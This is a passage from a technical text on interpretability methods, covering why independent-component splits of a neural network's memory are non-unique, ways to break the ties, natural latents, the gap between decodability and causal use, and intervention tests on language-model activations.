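The components found are usually not the only possible ones. Several splits reach the best possible score even in the smallest example memory so far, and for a flexible neural encoder there is no limit to their number. Both objectives reward components that are independent and together capture what matters, and components with very different meanings can meet these criteria equally well.

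### Counting equally good splits

In the four-state memory, let x be the half and y the colour. Their exclusive-or, x xor y, separates the northern odd and southern even cells from the rest. Any two of these three features are independent and together identify the state, so with Y = M three splits tie for the best score: x with y, x with x xor y, and y with x xor y. The names "half" and "colour" come from a map of the grid, but the algorithm works only with arbitrary state numbers, and their probabilities don't distinguish the first split from the other two.

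Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, studies such splits for their own sake. A **factorization** of a set is a collection of ways to divide it, such that choosing one part from each division always leaves exactly one element. A set of four has four factorizations, which are the three above and a trivial one that leaves the set unsplit. A set of eight has 1,681. One is trivial, 840 combine a two-valued part with a four-valued part, and 840 consist of three yes-or-no parts. The last number, which is also the number of ways to write an evolved agent's eight memory states as three binary digits, is

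8! / (2³ · 3!) = 840.

Eight states can be numbered in 8! ways. Dividing by 2³, for swapping the two values of any part, and by 3!, for reordering the parts, gives 840 ways to split the states into three two-valued parts. Combining three given bits by xor produces only 28 of these splits, and the other 812 mix the bits in less regular ways. If the eight states are equally likely, the parts are exactly independent in all 840. For 16 states, Garrabrant's count is more than 180 billion.

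Users can check for such a tie by running the annealing from many random starts and comparing the best solutions. If two runs found the same split, each component from one run shares nearly all its information with a single component from the other. If the best runs disagree, it would be misleading to publish one run's components as "the" structure of the memory.

### When unequal probabilities settle the matter

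The three-way tie depends on the probabilities being equal. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, studies independent sources that take a few discrete values and mix through operations such as xor. If u and v are independent bits and neither is constant, then v is independent of u xor v only if u is 50–50. Once v is known, u xor v equals either u or its opposite, and these are equally likely to be 1 only if u is 50–50. Yeredor proves that the sources are **identifiable** (the data determine them apart from trivial relabelling) if and only if none of them is uniform.

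The table gives the overlap in bits for each split of the four-state memory under different probabilities. All three splits always identify the state, so only their overlap matters in choosing between them.

| Probabilities | x with y | x with x xor y | y with x xor y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North 80%, odd 50%, independent | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| North 60%, odd 70%, independent | 0 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
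| North 50%, odd 50%, linked so that north goes with odd and south with even 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

When both bits are independent and unbalanced, the method favours half and colour, provided there are enough data to distinguish 0.02 bits from zero. The 11-by-11 grid of Klyubin and colleagues is much closer to the first row. There the half overlaps as little with x xor y as with the colour, so a person chooses colour as the second feature by looking at the maps.

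### Linear methods

The classic way to find independent parts in real-valued data is **independent component analysis**. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of hidden independent sources, M = AZ, and looks for the linear transformation that undoes the mixing. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) sets out when this works. If A is invertible, there is no noise, and at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to order, scale, sign and offset. Those four are always undetermined. For example, doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves the data unchanged.

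Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance show why Gaussians are an exception. They form a round cloud of points, and the coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are independent. Two uniform sources form a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, a point at the far end of one diagonal has to be near the middle of the other, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the algorithm can look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Uniform bits are a similar exception for xor mixtures, because mixing by xor brings bits closer to 50–50.

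A related method, independent subspace analysis, assumes that sources form independent groups but allows dependence within each group. According to Forré, it recovers the groups only up to an invertible transformation within each group and a reordering of groups of equal size. The method seems well suited to the transformers studied by Shai and colleagues, which stored beliefs about five unrelated processes in nearly separate two-dimensional subspaces.

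The **information sieve**, which Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced in 2016, does not assume linearity. It finds the single factor that explains the most multi-information among a set of variables, recodes the data so that the remainder contains no information about that factor, and repeats the search on the remainder. This orders the factors by how much dependence they explain, from most to least. But the sieve explains dependence between variables that someone has already chosen, whereas the parallel bottleneck divides a single variable. If the input is x and y from the four-state memory, the two are independent, so there is no dependence for the sieve to explain. The same is true if the input is x and x xor y, so the sieve cannot be used to choose between those descriptions either.

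### Nonlinear encoders

Independent component analysis gets its uniqueness from allowing only linear transformations. The parallel bottleneck allows any mapping, and then independence rules out almost nothing.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Given two dependent variables, such as height and weight, we keep height and replace weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine the weight. We could just as well keep weight and turn height into a percentile, or start with an arbitrary combination of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls the result "absurd", since any observed variable could pass as an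 independent component.

The pair with a three-valued T2 in the four-state memory was a discrete version of this construction. The construction works even for the memory with the probabilities of Bédard's horses, which no two fixed, non-constant readouts can split exactly. T1 records whether the favourite won. If another horse won, T2 names it. If the favourite won, T2 names one of the other seven at random, with the odds they would have in a race without the favourite. The overlap is zero, each component stores 1 bit, and with Y = M the pair reaches the best possible score for every β above 1.

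The same construction works for every memory and every fixed readout T1, as long as T2 can have enough values and some randomness of its own. When Y = M, the objective therefore does not rank any choice of T1 above another, unless the user limits the number of values.

### The impossibility theorem

Neural network researchers face the same problem in **disentanglement**, which means learning a representation whose parts correspond to the real factors behind the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible in general without labels or further assumptions.

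Suppose that two or more independent continuous factors, z, generate the data. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. One such f converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard Gaussian values, applies a rotation that mixes all of them, and reverses the conversions. A second generator that takes f(z), undoes f, and then applies the original generator produces identical data. A representation that separates the factors of one generator mixes those of the other, and no amount of data can show which generator is the real one.

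Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They compared six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

One of their findings is directly relevant to neural versions of the parallel bottleneck. The penalties made the noisy components nearly uncorrelated, as intended. But people usually use the components' means, without the noise, as the representation, and for most of the methods these means became more dependent as the penalty grew. A low overlap between the noisy components is therefore no evidence that their means are independent.

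The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a particular model might naturally recover the real factors rather than a scrambled version. Later work has mostly looked for assumptions that guarantee this. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the problem as resolved when an extra observed variable, such as a time segment or an experimental condition, changes the factors' distributions enough.

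### What can break the tie

The relevance variable Y is the method's built-in way to choose between possible sets of components. Y determines which information the components keep, but it has much less influence on how the method divides that information between them. Any two of x, y and x xor y identify the state, so any such pair captures all the information that M has about Y, whatever Y is.

When the components are blurred, some choices capture slightly more information than others. Suppose again that Y gives the correct colour 90% of the time and the correct half 80% of the time. At β = 3, one component stores the colour almost perfectly and the other stores a blurred version of the half. Storing a blurred x xor y in place of the half would capture slightly less, because recovering the half from it also requires the colour, which is not stored exactly. The difference is less than 0.002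 bits and vanishes as β grows.

**Side information** tells the method what to ignore. Chechik and Tishby (2002), in *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, add an irrelevance variable to the ordinary bottleneck and minimise

I(M;T) − β [I(T;Y⁺) − γ I(T;Y⁻)].

Y⁺ is the relevance variable, Y⁻ is the irrelevance variable, and γ (not the γ of the parallel objective) sets the penalty for information about Y⁻. In an artificial example, the table for Y⁺ contained a strong pattern and a weak one. The ordinary bottleneck with two clusters found the strong pattern. When Chechik and Tishby supplied a second table containing only a pattern like the strong one, their method found the weak pattern.

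They also tried to separate messages from two very similar newsgroups, one about PC hardware and one about Mac hardware. The method first grouped 2,000 words into 100 clusters, using messages from four science newsgroups as side information, and then used the best clusters to sort the messages. The side information raised the average accuracy from about 55% to about 63%, where guessing would give about 50%.

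In the four-state memory, declaring the colour irrelevant steers a single component away from the colour but does not single out the half. Both x and x xor y carry 1 bit of information about the state and none about the colour, so they tie. Side information works best when the unwanted structure visibly affects each candidate separately.

**Several environments** can break the tie completely. Suppose the agent starts in the north 80% of the time in one environment, and on an odd cell 80% of the time in another. The first creates an overlap of 0.28 bits between y and x xor y, and the second creates the same overlap between x and x xor y. Half and colour are the only pair that is independent in both. A user could add this to the objective by penalising I(T1;T2|E), where E is the environment. The environments may differ in how often each factor takes each value, but the memory must encode the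 factors the same way in all of them.

The theory of nonlinear independent component analysis uses the same idea. Each environment adds its own independence conditions, and a solution that mixes the sources is unlikely to satisfy them all. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that, with more environments than sources and enough variation between them, each source can be recovered up to a transformation of that source alone, though their order cannot.

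Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, use environments to select features rather than divide them. Their network learns its features in the first environment. In later environments it adjusts only a mask that can switch features off, which removes features tied to one environment. In their example of recognising cows, the mask should keep the animal's shape and remove the green pasture.

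**Time** can have a similar effect. Suppose that x changes on 10% of steps and y on 30%, independently of each other. The three splits still tie at any single moment. But x and y are each more likely to stay the same than to change, so Yeredor's result applies to the changes. Changes in x xor y share 0.04 bits of information with changes in x and 0.46 bits with changes in y, while changes in x and y share none. A method that compares successive memory states can therefore find the original pair.

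**Symmetry** uses knowledge of what certain operations do. Rotating the 11-by-11 grid by 180 degrees swaps north and south (apart from the middle row) but doesn't change the colours. Moving one step east changes the colour but not the half. The feature x xor y changes under both operations, so half and colour form the only split in which each operation changes one part and not the other.

*Structure and Information Parsimony* (Charvin, 2026) develops this idea with generalised information bottlenecks. One version separates a "class", which the operations never change, from a "pose", which tracks their effects. The separation is exact only if the operations act the same way on every class. Charvin calls this assumption "highly non-generic" and replaces it with a weaker one that also covers random and irreversible actions.

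**Limits on the encoder** are the remaining option, and linearity is the simplest of them. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) obtains uniqueness without auxiliary variables by assuming that the mixing is sparse. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) instead requires, in Forré's description, that small changes in different sources move the data in perpendicular directions. This excludes the Darmois construction, but nobody has shown that it guarantees a unique answer. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that also requiring the mixing to preserve all small distances would be too strict, because only linear mixtures satisfy both conditions.

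All these limits are assumptions about how the network turned the factors into activations. If a network mixes its factors nonlinearly, a linear encoder may find the same components on every run, but those components may still be wrong.

### Factors that are correlated in the world

So far the real factors have been independent, and the difficulty has been that other splits are independent too. If the real factors are correlated, requiring independent components favours the wrong split over the real one.

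In the last row of the table above, north and odd go together 80% of the time. Half and colour then share 0.28 bits, but x xor y is independent of each of them. All three splits capture the full 1.72 bits of the state, so the β objective scores half and colour 0.28 bits worse than either split that uses x xor y. The γ objective multiplies this gap by 1 + γ, to about 3.1 bits at γ = 10. No setting of β or γ reverses the ranking. The method would therefore split the memory into the half and whether the colour is the usual one for that half.

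This description may be accurate, and it even follows the way the data arose if the half is determined first and the colour then usually matches it. But its parts are not the ones a person would want to examine or change separately. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that when factors are correlated, as foot size and body height are, a model that assumes independent components cannot fit the data optimally while giving each factor its own component, so training favours entangled components. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that the conflict remains even with labels, because no encoder can put correlated factors into independent parts without losing some of their information.

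That paper proposes requiring conditional independence instead. In the linked memory, half and colour have no conditional mutual information given either factor, since a factor has no uncertainty left once we know it. The pair x and x xor y fails this test because, given y, each determines the other, and they share 0.72 bits.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, give a fuller definition, which requires each component to be both minimal and sufficient for its own factor. For a factor F and a component T, with M in place of their raw data, the two conditions are:

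- **Minimal:** I(T;M|F) = 0. Once we know the factor, the component tells nothing more about the memory.
- **Sufficient:** I(F;M|T) = 0. Once we know the component, the rest of the memory tells nothing more about the factor.

Neither condition requires the components to be independent of each other. In the paper's example, a component that stores the shape of a banana also suggests that the fruit is yellow. The definition permits this as long as the component contains no information about colour beyond what the shape implies.

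Almudévar and Ortega prove that, once its own factor is known, a minimal component gives no further information about the other factors or about irrelevant details such as shadows. They also prove that a component is sufficient exactly when the whole representation contains everything the data reveal about the factor and that one component contains all of this information.

In the linked memory, a component that holds the colour passes both tests for the colour. A component that holds x xor y fails both, because it has 0.72 bits too much information about the memory and lacks 1 bit about the colour. We can calculate these numbers only because we know the factors. We can therefore use the definition to grade a split against known factors, but not to find the factors in an unlabelled memory.

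Some methods do not penalize overlap. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains components so that mixing parts from different examples still gives valid results. When one to three pairs of factors were mildly correlated in a set of artificial images, one measure of disentanglement fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. Results varied by a similar amount between training runs, so any real drop was small.

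### Natural latents

Another way to single out a component is to ask whether a different system would have to contain it too. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, or **latents**, which may differ between the agents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob uses.

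The answer involves two conditions on a latent L:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given L, so L accounts for everything they share.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone determines L, and so does X2 alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a **natural latent**. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either region, and the regions' detailed states are independent given the temperature.

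By the central theorem, any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. This is because everything X1 and X2 have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, hers is a function of his. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, so they can differ only in how their values are labeled.

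Conversely, among latents that mediate, only natural ones have the guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1, or he could use X2. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Both batches will nearly always have the same majority. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the majority in the first is about 0.058 bits, which is the error in redundancy. The theorem's upper bound is the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

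The parallel bottleneck divides one internal state into parts that share as little information as possible, whereas a natural latent is information that separate parts of the world all share. Suppose a memory has eight equally likely states made of three independent bits, x, a and b. If the only requirement is independence, there are 840 ways to split the memory into three bits. If one part of the world, X1, consists of x and a, and another, X2, consists of x and b, then x is a natural latent, and any other natural latent is the same bit under different labels. There is still more than one way to describe the rest of X1, since a and x xor a work equally well.

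An exact natural latent often doesn't exist. Two coins that match 80% of the time have none, because the only thing each coin alone determines with certainty is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the coins dependent. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. The guarantee also assumes that both agents divide the observations the same way. It ensures that a translation between their latents exists, but that translation may be hard to find or compute.

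The two conditions can be used to check a component of a trained network in a way that the bottleneck objective does not. A user can divide the input into two parts, such as two distant passages of a text, and measure how well each part alone predicts the component and how much information the parts still share once the component is known. If the prediction errors and the remaining shared information are close to zero, any other model that makes the same predictions about the two parts, through latents that fully explain their connection, must contain nearly all of the component's information. Independence between components does not guarantee this on its own.

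## Does a component show what the model uses?

A component shows what M contains, but the rest of the model may ignore it, even if every run of the method finds the same component. Three claims about a feature F need separate evidence:

- **Presence:** M carries information about F, so I(M;F) is above zero.
- **Readability:** a decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, can predict F from M.
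- **Use:** the model's later computation depends on what M records about F, so changing that record can change the output.

The parallel bottleneck is evidence that M contains information about F, because a component can't carry more information about F than M does. A fitted decoder is evidence that this information can be read out, but neither is evidence that the model uses it.

For example, the agent that moves left in the northern states and right in the southern ones never uses the colour, although its memory holds the colour in readable form. If the four-state memory instead had one unit for the half (north or south) and one for the exclusive-or of half and colour, the colour would still be present, but a linear decoder would get it right in at most three of the four states. A later layer that can compute an exclusive-or could still use it.

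Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a decoder can recover and what the model uses, in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector from which it reads the answer. In the middle layers, a linear decoder recovered the count only weakly from patches that contained a shape. Yet copying such a patch's vector from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the decoder was over 90% accurate on these patches, but copying their vectors no longer changed the answer.

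### Separating the decoder's work from the model's

A powerful decoder can work out a feature that the model never computed. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The task was to use the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to recover the location of every object after every sentence.

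The decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, using learned rules for how these facts change from one sentence to the next. It then applied a fixed rule that a held object is where its holder is and an object nobody holds stays where it was. It located the objects correctly 98.1% of the time.

Liu then gave the same kind of decoder only the input embeddings of each sentence, the vectors for its words before the model processes them in context. The decoder was 98.5% accurate. Each sentence states who moved or what they picked up, and the decoder could track the consequences by itself. Its success on the hidden states therefore did not show that the language model tracks the objects. A version that read each hidden state separately, without the rules for change, was only 46.2% accurate.

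The data-processing inequality still holds here, but the limit is set by the information in all of the decoder's input. This decoder received the hidden states of a whole story, so its accuracy can exceed what any single state would allow.

Several controls help to separate the two contributions:

- **Use the raw input.** Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, call a model's representation of the world "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input.
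- **Replace the early layers with a random function.** If a decoder of the same kind does as well on the result, the trained layers deserve little credit.
- **Assign random labels to words.** *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a decoder can score well by memorising word identities. One that also learns random labels easily is probably doing so.
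- **Supply a known shortcut.** *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, which pairs the representation with a control variable C, such as the word's identity. The quantity of interest is then I(M;F|C), the information about F that M adds to C.

A decoder that passes all these tests may still rely on information that the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and compared those that mattered to a decoder with those that mattered to the model. Removing features that mattered to both changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the decoder.

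### Components that carry more than their names

In a **concept bottleneck model**, designers train each internal variable Zj to predict a named concept Cj, and the model computes its answer from these variables. A user should then be able to correct a mistaken concept by changing its variable. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that Zj can still carry other information. For example, a variable that encoded the entire input X would also predict the concept. Changing that variable would change the other information too, so the effect on the answer would not come from the concept alone.

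Their remedy is to penalise

I(Zj;X|Cj),

the information that Zj carries about the input beyond the concept. This is the "minimal" condition from Almudévar and Ortega's definition of disentanglement, now used in training. In practice, a small extra predictor guesses Zj from Cj, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the guess and the variable's mean. For a yes-or-no concept the guess is always 3 or −3, so training pulls all images that contain the concept towards the same value.

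To measure leakage, they withheld some known factors from the list of concepts, then estimated how much the internal variables reduced uncertainty about those factors once the concepts were known. The table compares leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model and in one trained under the strongest penalty, for withheld factors relevant to the task.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
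|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (controlled scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (controlled scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the controlled scenes, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the task accuracy. The task was to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts barely predict, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy had depended on information outside those concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little. Accuracy on the concepts hardly changed on any dataset.

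Leakage also affected interventions. Setting several concepts to their correct values sometimes increased the ordinary model's errors. These corrections generally helped the penalised models more, except on AwA2, where there was little leakage and all the methods performed about equally.

The same problem can arise with the parallel bottleneck, because a person usually names a component after looking at its map. Computing I(T;M|F), where F is the feature the name refers to, checks for this. If T is a fixed readout of M, this quantity equals H(T|F), the uncertainty about the component that remains once the feature is known. For example, a four-valued component that holds both half and colour predicts the half perfectly, but calling it "the half" leaves out 1 bit.

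### The model's own output as the target

Setting Y to the model's output partly answers the question of what the model uses, because the components then drop information that does not help to predict that agent's move, such as the colour.

But I(T1,T2;Y) still measures association. Suppose a memory has two registers, A and B, which both record the half, and the later computation reads only A, so only a change to A would affect the move. Each register carries 1 bit about the move. Because they always agree, the observed data contain only two memory states, and no value of β or γ can reveal which register the computation reads.

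M can even predict the output without affecting it. If M is the activation at one layer and a skip connection carries the input past that layer, both M and the output may reflect the same fact about the input. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial in which healthier patients choose the treatment. A bottleneck would keep information about the patients' health because health predicts the outcome whether or not the drug works.

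*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) replaces the objective's usual relevance term with a measure of how the target responds when someone sets the compressed variable. Calculating this measure requires the distribution of outcomes after an intervention, or a way to derive that distribution from observations. For a neural network, a researcher can intervene directly and measure the outcomes.

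### An intervention test

The test below changes T1 and holds T2 fixed, with the model's output as Y.

1. **Write down a prediction.** State how the output should change if T1 holds what its name suggests. The bottleneck's decoder q(y|t1,t2) can also supply a numerical forecast.
2. **Choose two held-out inputs with different values of T1.** Run the model on both and record their activations, m for the input to be changed and m′ for the source of the new value. Compute their components, (t1,t2) and (t1′,t2′).
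3. **Combine the components.** Take t1′ from the source and keep t2, giving (t1′,t2).
4. **Map back to activations.** Find an activation m̂ whose components are (t1′,t2).
5. **Finish the run.** Put m̂ in place of m and let the later layers compute the output.
6. **Compare.** Check the new output against the original output and the forecast q(y|t1′,t2).
7. **Run the controls.** Change T2 while holding T1, then repeat the test with random components of the same size.

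One random control isn't enough. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), three random draws under the same procedure changed the model's choice at rates from 2% to 57%, so the choice of draw could reverse the comparison with the real intervention.

Step 4 is easy if the components are groups of coordinates under an invertible linear map A. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

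m̂ = A⁻¹[(1 − D)Am + DAm′].

D keeps the coordinates of T1 and sets the others to zero, and 1 is the identity matrix. The formula transforms both activations, swaps the coordinates of T1, and transforms the result back.

In the four-state memory, the experimenter overwrites "north, odd" with "south, odd". If the agent then moves right instead of left, and changing the colour alone never affects the move, the agent uses the half and not the colour.

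The result depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose T2 is the exclusive-or of half and colour, as in one of the equally good splits. Changing the half while holding T2 fixed then changes the colour too, so "north, odd" becomes "south, even". The test therefore evaluates T1 and T2 as a pair, and its result for T1 can change if T2 is defined differently.

If changing a component doesn't change the output, the model may still use that component. If the model keeps two copies of a fact and either is enough, changing one may have no effect. Later layers can also compensate for the change.

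### When several activations fit the same components

After compression, two or more states usually share the same component values. In the eight-state compass example, each pair of component values stood for two neighbouring sectors. An experimenter who sets the components must still choose one of the two sectors, and the agent may behave differently in each.

One option is to use a recorded activation with the required components. This activation is normal, but it includes everything else about the input it came from. Averaging all such activations removes some of those details, but the average may not resemble any real activation. Changing m as little as possible to get the required components preserves most of its other information, but can also produce an abnormal activation.

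The lost information indicates how much this choice could matter. Suppose Y is the output and the later layers receive only M. If I(M;Y|T1,T2) is zero, all recorded activations with the same components lead to the same distribution of outputs. If the lost information is above zero, the experimenter should repeat the test with several choices of m̂ and report how much the results vary. An invertible map avoids the ambiguity because it keeps every remaining coordinate, which the swap holds fixed.

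### When the new activation is abnormal

A unique map back can still produce an activation that the model never has on real inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius r. Two points on its edge are (r,0) and (0,r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r,r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that enough of these swaps will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

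Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect what the later layers compute, but it can also activate a **hidden pathway**, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. In one of Grant and colleagues' small examples, an intervention was supposed to turn class B into class A. For one of the two class-B activations, it succeeded only by switching on a unit that was inactive for every normal member of both classes. The output was as predicted, but it gave no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

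Independence between the components reduces this risk. If T1 and T2 are exactly independent, any values that occur separately also occur together, so (t1′,t2) is a normal combination. If they are dependent, the combination may never occur on normal inputs. For example, suppose normal activations have the form (a,0), the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, and the components are the sum and difference of the coordinates. Both components are 1 for the activation (1,0) and 3 for (3,0). Changing the sum from 1 to 3 while holding the difference at 1 gives (2,1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero, even though neither component affects the output on normal inputs. A method that penalises overlap would avoid this split, because the sum and difference are identical on normal inputs.

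Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions find hidden pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and made sure these pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts. They then tried to make the models switch between "he" and "she" using **distributed alignment search**, which trains the map A so that swapping coordinates produces the desired answer. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the pathway. The activations from these swaps tended to be closer to normal activations than those from genuine successes, so their distance from normal did not make them stand out.

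Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted units in these layers to their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside those ranges. But the check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes from the fourth kind of pathway, in which each unit stays within its own range and only the combination is unusual.

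The parallel bottleneck does not train its components to make swaps succeed, so it is less likely than distributed alignment search to rely on a hidden pathway. Tuning the map from the components back to the representation until the output matches the prediction would reintroduce the problem.

### Swapping subspaces in language models

The method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* has a similar aim to the parallel bottleneck when Y = M. It rotates the activations and divides the coordinates into groups, using a training objective that roughly minimises the multi-information between the groups. If two groups still share too much information, the method merges them. Because a rotation is invertible, the coordinates after a swap map back to exactly one activation vector.

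One test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. The researchers ran the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year, then copied one subspace at a time from that run into the original run. If a subspace holds the starting year, this swap should make the model less likely to choose a number above 32.

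Of the 13 subspaces, one with 64 dimensions lowered the total probability of valid answers by 0.297, averaged over 1,000 sentences. None of the other 12 lowered it by more than 0.054. The effect was mostly in one subspace, although the method had received no information about years. The researchers chose the method's settings by their scores on five tests, including this one, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

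A second experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement about a Nobel laureate's field and then asked for the field. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the values of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a run about an invented person raised this rate to 100%, which suggests that the subspace helps the model retrieve what it already knows. Another run changed only the first mention of the laureate to an invented name, which disrupts copying from the text. Swapping in the 256-dimensional subspace's values from that run had no effect, but swapping in those of a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected copying. The researchers caution that either subspace might hold supporting information, such as the person's name, instead of the knowledge itself.

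*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) shows why it is useful to compare a learned subspace with control subspaces of the same size. Swapping the learned subspace redirected 58.8% of a language model's answers to a different relation, while swapping a control subspace redirected at most 3.3%. Swapping everything outside the learned subspace had no effect.

Even a real change in behaviour can have a simpler explanation than the intended one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), removing directions associated with language raised accuracy on multilingual reasoning problems. But switching the worked examples and the answer cue to English or Chinese, without changing the activations, reproduced the pattern. The gain probably came from moving the model's answers into those languages. When answers also had to be in the problem's language to count as correct, the edit that had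 maximised accuracy performed worse.
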